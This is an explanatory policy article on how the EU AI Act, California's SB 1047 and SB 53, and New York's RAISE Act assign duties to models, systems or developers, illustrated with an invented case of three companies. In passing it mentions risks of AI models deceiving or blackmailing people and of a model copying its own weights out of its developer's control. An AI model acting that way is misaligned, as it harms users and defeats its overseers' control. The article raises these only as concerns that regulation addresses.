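# Models, systems or developers: where the EU AI Act and US frontier AI laws place their duties, and what that means for a ban on superintelligence

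## What a law can regulate: models, systems and developers

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can regulate trained models, the systems built around them, or the companies that make either. The European Union's AI Act has one group of duties for models and another for systems. California and New York place duties on companies, and use the amount of computation behind a model to determine which companies their laws cover.

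Whether a law regulates models, systems or developers matters in practice because a single model can run inside thousands of products, and one company can train it, another can alter it, and a third can sell it to the public under a different name. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, involve the same choice, because a prohibition has to specify who may not do what, and with what technology.

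### A chatbot and the model inside it

In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system with a language model, GPT-3.5, inside it. Users typed into a web page that the company OpenAI ran, and the model produced the answers.

A model of this kind consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, software gives the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction of the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process an enormous number of times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the same weights serve every user. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes weights as the files that contain what the AI learned, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The other part of the model is its architecture, the exact specification of the operations that combine the weights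 with an input to produce an output.

Developers store all this as files, and anyone with access can copy them and build a new system around the weights without the original company's safeguards. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, raised this concern in its *Glossary* about models whose developers have released the weights to the public. It also listed several kinds of weights, including those from the main training run, intermediate checkpoints and later fine-tuned versions, so "the model" may refer to more than one set of weights.

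Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and written as a power of ten, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total can be hard to count because developers train in stages. After the original training run, they may fine-tune the model on narrower material or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest models, includes these later stages in the total. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

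The system is everything that turns the model into a product. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the surrounding software puts the company's standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of it. The software may also look up documents in a database and add the relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation), and a filter may screen the question. The model then receives the text and computes a reply, which another filter may check before the user sees it. Many products also have scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory that lasts from one step to the next, repeated attempts at a task, or other AI agents to work with. Scaffolding can greatly change what a product can do without changing the model's weights.

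### Where the model stops

That division is good enough for conversation, but legal duties need a sharper one. To find one, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected definitions from governments, standards bodies, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, and screened 896 academic records, of which 37 qualified. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. These counts are rough because they include some duplicates and many of the definitions paraphrase one another. But the imbalance fits the team's finding that definitions of a model are often derivative and amount to little more than "a component of a system".

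Part of the trouble is that many official definitions descend from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew on the textbook, and the OECD's wording then influenced international standards, US guidance and the EU's AI Act. In the textbook, a model is an agent's picture of the world. It predicts the results of an action, and another part of the agent chooses which action to take. A language model does not fit this description well, because its output often is the choice of action. The OECD widened its definition to cover such models. Sun and colleagues find five different descriptions of a model in the OECD's 2024 memorandum alone, including a representation of something, a component of a system and a function from inputs to outputs. The OECD said in the same document that it was leaving liability aside, so it did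 not write these descriptions to allocate liability.

Developers' labels have shifted too. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onwards, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document also describes product-level safety filtering.

Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as trained parameters (the weights) together with their architecture. They would define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. To decide whether a part belongs to the model, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Architecture would fail this test, but they include it because parameters cannot compute anything without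 it.

| Part | What it is in a chatbot | Where Sun and colleagues place it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts | Model |
| Architecture | The specification for computing with the weights | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra trained weights that attaches to an unchanged model | Model |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions | System |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the software looks up and adds to a question | System |
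| Temperature | A setting that affects which word comes next | A setting, outside the model |
| Memory, planning and tool modules | Scaffolding | System |
| Input and output filters | Screens that block or change text | System, though perhaps model if the filter has trained parameters |
| User's message and intermediate calculations | Data that exists only while the product runs | Neither |

Filters are hard to classify as part of the model or part of the system. Some follow hand-written rules, while others are trained and so contain trained parameters. Sun and colleagues' classification allows that trained filters may count as part of the model, but their discussion of EU law treats filters as parts of the system. Another of their rules might resolve this inconsistency. It groups trained parts into one model when they work together to produce a single output and are of no use separately.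 Under that rule, a filter that can run by itself would look more like a second, smaller model inside the same system.

Sun and colleagues also leave open whether retrieval data and the tools available to an agent are part of the system, though they include a retrieval database if the company has built it into the product. The question is difficult because a chatbot may search both a private archive of company documents, which looks like part of the chatbot, and the public web, which does not.

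The paper that draws this distinction argues that it is valuable in law to the extent that it reflects a real division of control, with one company making the model and another making the product. If that division fades, the paper argues, lawmakers should revise or abandon the distinction.

### The laws

Four texts carry most of the comparison between models, systems and developers.

- **EU AI Act.** This regulation entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI systems according to the risk of their use and, since 2 August 2025, general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
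- **California's SB 1047.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed this bill in September 2024. It would have applied only to developers of large frontier models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes.
- **California's SB 53.** Newsom signed this law on transparency and incident reporting on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).
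- **New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, which also deals with safety frameworks and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has a frontier AI law as well, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, but it falls outside the comparison.

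These laws do not use "model" and "system" in the same way. The EU AI Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model but gives no general definition of a model, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Zooming in on AI*. California's law defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly the EU's definition of a *system*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same words in its official text, *Section 1420 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026). Read literally, this definition would cover a whole chatbot, including its filters and system prompt.

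Sun and colleagues advise against this kind of drafting. If a word's technical meaning is too narrow for a law's purpose, they recommend that legislators explicitly widen the law's scope rather than redefine the word. The drafting probably does little harm in California and New York, because both states define weights separately and count only the computing used for training and later modification. It may also matter little while the same company trains a model and runs the main product built around it. Once different companies do these things, it will be unclear from the word "model" which of them made what the statute describes.

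### Five questions in every statute

It is more useful to ask what work each unit does in a law. Anyone who drafts one has to settle five things.

The *trigger* is the fact that brings a model, system or company under the law. It could be a quantity of training compute, a level of revenue, or a use such as hiring. The *duty-bearer* is the person or company that must comply and that the state can penalise. What the duty is *about* can differ from the trigger. For example, a company might come under a law because of one large model and then owe the government an account of its security practices. The duty begins at a *starting event*, such as the beginning of a training run, the first use inside the company, or a sale. The *remedy* can be a fine, an order to withdraw a service, or an order to delete a model's weights. It can also apply to a different unit from the one that caused the complaint.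 In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service partly over the data used to train the underlying model.

SB 53 shows that a legislature can freely combine these approaches in one law. The table draws on the statutory text in AGORA's archive and, for the remedy, on Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

| Question | Answer in SB 53 | Unit |
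|---|---|---|
| What triggers the law? | A general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute; for the heavier duties, also group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Model, then company |
| Who bears the duty? | The person who trained the model or began to train it | Company |
| What is the duty about? | Catastrophic risk from the developer's models, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use | Model and company conduct |
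| Which event starts it? | For some duties, making a new model available to outsiders; for others, discovering a serious incident or a regular reporting date | Model release, incident or calendar |
| What does the remedy act on? | A civil penalty that the state's Attorney General enforces | Company's money |

The table has no separate row for systems, but they still matter under the statute. In AGORA's text, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Anyone applying that exclusion would have to examine the whole system to determine which part caused the harm.

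New York law links the company's duties more closely to the model. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer (a company over thresholds like those in the table) may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its required share. This duty falls on the company and restricts its activity with a particular kind of model. The RAISE Act's general penalties also fall on the company, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

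Keeping the questions separate also helps clarify the arguments over these laws. Someone who thinks 10^26 operations is a poor measure of danger objects to the trigger. They may be right, but that doesn't settle whether developers should be the ones held responsible or whether their duties should begin before release. Someone could also believe that companies should bear the duties and still want a model's compute to determine which companies those are.

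### An invented case

The following facts make it easier to see where the designs part.

Company A has $200 million in annual revenue. It trains a model, M, with 3×10^26 FLOP. It runs M only internally for six months, then sells access to it.

Company B builds M into a hiring tool.

Company C fine-tunes M. This takes 4×10^25 FLOP, about 13% of the compute that went into M, and costs C $12 million.

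Company A also distils M into a smaller model, S, by training S on M's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. S takes 10^24 FLOP, one three-hundredth of M's total, and costs $6 million.

In the terms that Sun and colleagues propose, M, S and C's fine-tuned version of M are models, and B's hiring tool is a system that contains M. A carried out a very large training run although its revenue is fairly modest. B's product directly affects people looking for work, although B changed none of M's weights. C's version keeps M's architecture and starts from M's weights, while S has its own weights and gets its abilities from M's outputs.

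## The EU AI Act's separate duties for models and systems

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems more carefully than the California and New York laws do, giving each its own definition, duties and often supervisor. Article 2 of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, and to providers that place general-purpose AI models on that market. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The rules on systems also cover deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work.

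### Why a law about systems gained a chapter on models

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about AI systems. The proposal ranked systems by their use, because how dangerous a technique is can depend on where it is used. Facial recognition software, for example, may sort holiday photographs or pick suspects out of a crowd.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position six days later, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. They reached an informal agreement that December, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. In its guide to the Act, the law firm VdA also notes that large language models developed significantly during the negotiations.

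A large language model is hard to rank by use because it has no particular use until somebody builds a product on it. Legislators had reason not to leave all the duties with the companies that build these products, since those companies usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the weights, and many of them may depend on the same model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this dependence as a reason for the model rules. Companies that build on a model need to understand it before they can meet their own duties. The guidelines also cite systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such harm can spread through every product that contains the model, so checking products one at a time may not be enough.

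### A component and the thing that contains it

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies whether the company sells access to the model over the internet or publishes its weights.

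Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT is an example. A hiring tool built on the same model is also an AI system, but it falls outside this definition because it has only one purpose.

According to recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, AI models are "essential components of AI systems" but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission quotes the recital in its answers to common questions about the Act.

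Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own product still has the duties for models, in addition to those for systems.

The recital gives one example of an added component but no general test for sorting the other parts of a product, so it is unclear whether a trained filter or a fine-tuning adapter belongs to the model or the system. The European Commission's guidelines reduce some of this uncertainty by reading "model" broadly. Because techniques such as merging two sets of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as development of the same model.

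This reading helps regulators because a provider can't escape its duties by giving each fine-tuned version a new name. It also means a "model" in EU practice is closer to a product line than to a single set of weights.

### Duties on systems depend on use

Article 5 prohibits a few uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems, followed by systems such as chatbots that are subject to transparency duties. The Act creates almost no duties for all other systems, apart from a general one to support AI literacy among staff. When it proposed the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of systems would need to meet no requirements.

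A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or it may have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

Providers have most of the duties for high-risk systems. Before they sell a system, they must set up risk management, control the quality of its data, ensure it keeps logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also register it in an EU database and supply instructions. Deployers must follow those instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and, for most Annex III uses, inform people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

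Much depends on how the provider describes a system's use in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 that cover systems presented as broadly applicable. If the provider doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats them as part of the system's intended purpose. For example, if a company sold a chatbot for "general assistance" and left its customers to use it for hiring, hiring would be part of the chatbot's intended purpose unless the company had excluded it.

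A general chatbot could then be high-risk even if nobody designed it for hiring or policing. This effect may be limited, since a provider could presumably clearly exclude those uses in its documents. Still, the draft shows how hard it is to assign a risk level by use to a system with hundreds of uses, which was the original problem with models.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Some transparency duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

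### Duties on models depend on breadth and capability

A provider of a general-purpose model has duties whatever its customers do with the model. Article 53 contains four, which the European Commission sets out in its questions and answers on the guidelines:

- keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the authorities on request;
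- give companies that build on the model the information they need about its capabilities, its limitations and how to integrate it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative if they publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data.

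The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 55 adds duties for these models that are about safety more than paperwork. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that implements the Act), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The systemic risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

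Article 55's duties are model duties mainly because a model triggers them. Much of the compliance work concerns the company, such as the locks, staff and network security needed to guard a data centre. The incident rules cover more than harm to customers. The European Commission also expects companies to report serious breaches in which someone steals a model's weights or a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

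Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign it have to explain their own measures to the AI Office, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information. The original Act allowed the Commission to give the code general validity across the EU, but the Digital Omnibus removed that power, so the code remains only one way to comply.

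### The 10^23 test for general-purpose models

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model without a numerical threshold, which leaves a company with a mid-sized model unsure whether its model qualifies. Under the "indicative criterion" in the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

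The European Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure. A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. One billion parameters is also the size that recital 98 gives as a sign of generality, and the Commission set its threshold to match.

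The guidelines allow that a model can meet the test without being general-purpose, or fail it and still be general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech generates text and is well over the threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one job. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only sharpen images or compose music. A chess model trained with the same compute is also over the threshold, but it fails the test because it generates none of the listed outputs.

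A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also, as an exception, be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines give no worked example of such a model. As training methods improve, small models that can do many things may become the more important exception, and companies will have little guidance beyond the definition itself.

The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

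The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. Mayer Brown's note of 30 July 2026 dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 further down. Its description matches the 2025 text, including the 10^23 threshold, so the July 2026 date is probably an error in the year and is weak evidence of a revision.

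### The 10^25 presumption and its limits

The higher threshold has firmer legal standing because it is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute (Article 51(2)). By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach this threshold with about 17 trillion training tokens.

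The presumption can stop matching the concept behind it, because the European Commission interprets "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it through secondary legislation. People disagree about whether the threshold is already out of date.

The guidelines expect a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before a large run starts, since it has to plan and reserve computing resources by then anyway. The estimate covers the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples that the provider discards. It may be off by up to 30%. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed that threshold. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking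 the total for as long as it develops the model.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example by submitting benchmark results or forecasts to show that it falls well short of the best models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

Under the guidelines, filters and other mitigations can help a provider comply with Article 55, but they don't exempt the model from it. Providers therefore can't avoid the article by arguing that their safeguards remove the risk, as many would like to. Denying the exemption makes sense if the aim is to regulate the capability itself, since the same weights can run without the filter.

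### Designation, where tools and autonomy count

The provider of a model under 10^25 FLOP can still face the heavier duties. The Commission may designate the model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcement. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

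Annex XIII lists the criteria. Some describe the model and its training, such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the amount of compute. Others measure its reach, including the number of business users in the EU. Point (e) covers capabilities, and the European Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive under that point.

Tools complicate the distinction between models and systems. Under the definitions of Sun and colleagues, software that gives a model a web browser or a memory belongs to the system. But the Commission can consider tool use when it decides how to classify the model, so the Act in effect allows it to judge a model partly by what the model could do inside a system.

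That seems sensible, since a model that is good at using tools is more dangerous than one that is not, even before anyone connects a tool to it. But a developer can't foresee all the scaffolding its customers will write, so a designation would have to be based on some assumption about the tools people are likely to use.

### An AI agent is usually both

An AI agent takes in information about its environment and acts on it, for instance by running code or placing an order on a website. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission thinks it doesn't need one, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, as it usually has some form of interface. The rules for models and the rules for systems then both apply.

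The Commission chose the word "typically" with some care, because "agent" has no legal definition, people use it for different things, and the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

At the system level, an agent's risk tier depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk. According to Mayer Brown, an agent that deals with people directly must identify itself as AI and, under guidelines the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also apply to agents.

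The model's provider has to consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when it assesses systemic risk. These model duties probably matter more than the system duties for the agents that most worry safety researchers. An agent that writes software may have no purpose listed in Annex III and may never interact with the public. As a system, it would then be close to unregulated, however capable it is. Most of the safety duties would fall on the company that trained the model, which may know little about the tools and permissions the agent's builder has added.

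### Who enforces the duties

The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through the AI Office. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line.

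The strongest of these powers concern the model itself. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission makes a request. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with a request.

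These powers would work well against a model that customers reach over the internet, because the company can switch off access. They would be much less effective once a model's weights are public, because copies on other people's computers would keep running. The strongest remedies in Article 93(1) concern the model's availability on the market, and the provision does not mention deleting weights or halting a training run.

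By early October 2026, the European Commission had held these powers for about two months. When it announced the start of enforcement, it opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower channel and a separate channel for companies that build on other firms' models. It did not name any provider under investigation in the announcement. The Commission could take some time to order a recall, because it may first want to evaluate the model and talk to the provider.

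Supervision of systems is more divided. National authorities oversee most of them, but the AI Office already had a role in monitoring systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus widened that role. Its final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrites Article 75(1) to give the AI Office sole charge of two groups of systems.

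One group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. The other consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning a service the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act because of its size.

The transfer of same-company systems has several exceptions, where specialist or national supervision continues:

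- systems related to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to systems on very large platforms and search engines. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. An unrelated company that uses the system still answers to its national authority. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the change took effect.

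AI Office officials overseeing these systems can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. If a national authority suspects an infringement, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

The Omnibus keeps the duties for models and systems separate but changes who checks compliance. A company that makes both the model and the product now usually deals with one supervisor, which can examine everything from training data to user interface. Whether the AI Office supervises a particular system often depends on whether the model's developer and the system's developer belong to the same corporate group. The Act is organised around models and systems, but it now also takes account of company ownership, at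 least to decide who supervises.

### Companies A and B under the Act

The invented companies from the previous section show how the Act divides these duties. Suppose that in the EU, Company A sells access to its language model, M, through a programming interface, and Company B sells a tool that uses M to rank job applicants. A and B have no common owner.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
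| Role | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Trigger | M's training compute of 3×10^26 FLOP, thirty times the Article 51 threshold | The tool's purpose, which is recruitment |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, security | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight, registration, instructions |
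| Start of duties | Already in force | 2 December 2027 |
| Supervisor | AI Office | National authority |

A's revenue does not affect whether the Act covers it. A earns $200 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties under California's SB 53, but in the EU it has the same duties as the largest AI companies. Revenue affects only the maximum fine, which is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover. Three per cent of A's turnover is $6 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million, a much larger share of revenue than the largest companies would risk.

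A must notify the Commission once it knows that M will pass 10^25 FLOP. A's duties are harder to determine during the six months when it runs M only internally, because most duties depend on placing the model on the market. If A later offers its own chatbot built on M, it also becomes a system provider, and the AI Office would then normally supervise both the chatbot and the model.

B changed none of M's weights, so it has no model duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. B's tool is high-risk because of what it does. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool that filters and ranks candidates as high-risk when its scores are the main input to a decision. A tool that only looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements would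 not be high-risk.

B is responsible for its tool's fairness and accuracy, but a problem may come from A's training data. B can test the tool's rankings and adjust its own software, and if that doesn't help, it depends on A. To help bridge this gap, Article 53 of the Act obliges A to explain M's capabilities and limitations to B, and B can complain to the AI Office if A does not. Article 25(4) also calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and the European Parliament and Council added a fine for breaking that rule. Information may not be enough if A itself doesn't know why M ranks some applicants above others.

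The employers who buy the tool are deployers. They have to oversee it and tell applicants about it, and they answer to national authorities.

Small changes in the facts can change who supervises the hiring tool and whether the high-risk rules apply to it. If A bought B, the AI Office would take over supervision from the national authority, even if the tool stayed the same. If B puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until B significantly changes its design. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether replacing M with a newer model would count as such a change, though the model may be the most important part of a product like this.

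Duties shift most if A supplies M to B outside the EU and clearly excludes any use of M on the EU market, but B sells its tool there anyway. Under the European Commission's guidelines, B then counts as the provider of M. B would have to document M, test it adversarially and protect its weights from theft, even though B did not train M and may never have held its weights.

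## The case for regulating the model: compute thresholds and SB 1047

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify the models whose providers have the heaviest duties. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, relied on compute even more. A company that trained only smaller models would have had no developer duties under the bill, whereas the AI Act requires some paperwork even for general-purpose models below its threshold. SB 1047 never became law, but it is the clearest American example of model-based regulation, and much of the argument over later laws began with it.

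### Why a law might start with the model

The main argument for regulating models is that dangerous abilities form in training. Suppose a model can give someone real help in making a biological weapon. It gained this ability in training, and the ability stays in the weights whether another company builds the model into a tutoring app or a search engine. That company probably can't find the ability, let alone remove it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine, which can go into civilian or military aircraft. The engine may be risky before anyone knows which aircraft it will go into.

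The argument is stronger when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If training produces a model that deceives or blackmails people, its users may be among the victims, so it makes little sense to leave prevention to them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this point even though it argues that laws should focus less on models and more on companies.

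Regulating the model can also avoid a lot of duplicated work. If 5,000 companies build on one model, a law about products may require all 5,000 to look for the same flaw, though most of them will know less than the developer does. Under a model-based law, the developer looks for the flaw once and its customers can use the model fairly freely. This suits a danger that every product inherits from the model, but it doesn't help with flaws that arise only in a particular product.

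There are also few enough developers for a regulator with a small staff to follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that between five and ten American firms were building frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in about 2023, write that a high compute threshold exempts smaller developers, which protects competition.

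The last part of the case is that a developer can estimate compute before it trains anything. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the "scaling laws" that make this estimate useful. Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls at a steady rate as developers add compute and data. A simple version of the relationship is

L ≈ E + k × C^(−α)

where L is the model's error, C is its training compute, and E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. The constants k and α come from fitting the formula to smaller training runs. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would cut the reducible part of the error by about 11%. A developer can therefore roughly forecast the result of a large run before paying for it, and so can a regulator who knows the planned compute.

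Caputo finds that prediction error correlates reasonably well with ability across many useful tasks, but that models occasionally show abilities nobody predicted. A regulator may be able to infer from a compute figure that a model will be strong overall, but not whether it will be able to break into a power company's network.

### Which models SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Some fine-tuned versions of covered models also counted, under lower thresholds.

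The cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million, so a developer would reach both thresholds at once. At half that price, a developer could use 2×10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the cost test because critics expected the bill to cover far more than frontier models as prices fell.

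From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold and updated it every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

Like the later state laws, the bill drew no clear line between a model and a system. It defined "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system and did not separately define a model. It did cover scaffolding indirectly. A "covered model derivative" included a copy of the model combined with other software, and "post-training modification" included giving the model tools or data. Developers would have had to describe how their tests assessed the risks of such changes, so testing the weights alone would not have been enough. It is unclear how well this would have worked, because a developer can only guess at much of what other people will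 build around its model.

### What the developer would have had to do

The trigger was a model, but the duties fell on a person or company. The bill defined a developer as whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, including by a large enough fine-tuning run. Some duties applied before training began. The developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
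- be able to shut the model down promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, and publish it with redactions for matters such as trade secrets;
- take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

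Under the shutdown duty, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run, the model and all its derivatives, but only those that the developer controlled. A company that had published its model's weights would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, since hospitals or power companies might depend on the model.

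The safety protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. From 2026, an independent auditor would have made that check every year. A senior officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have protected employees who reported their concerns to the state.

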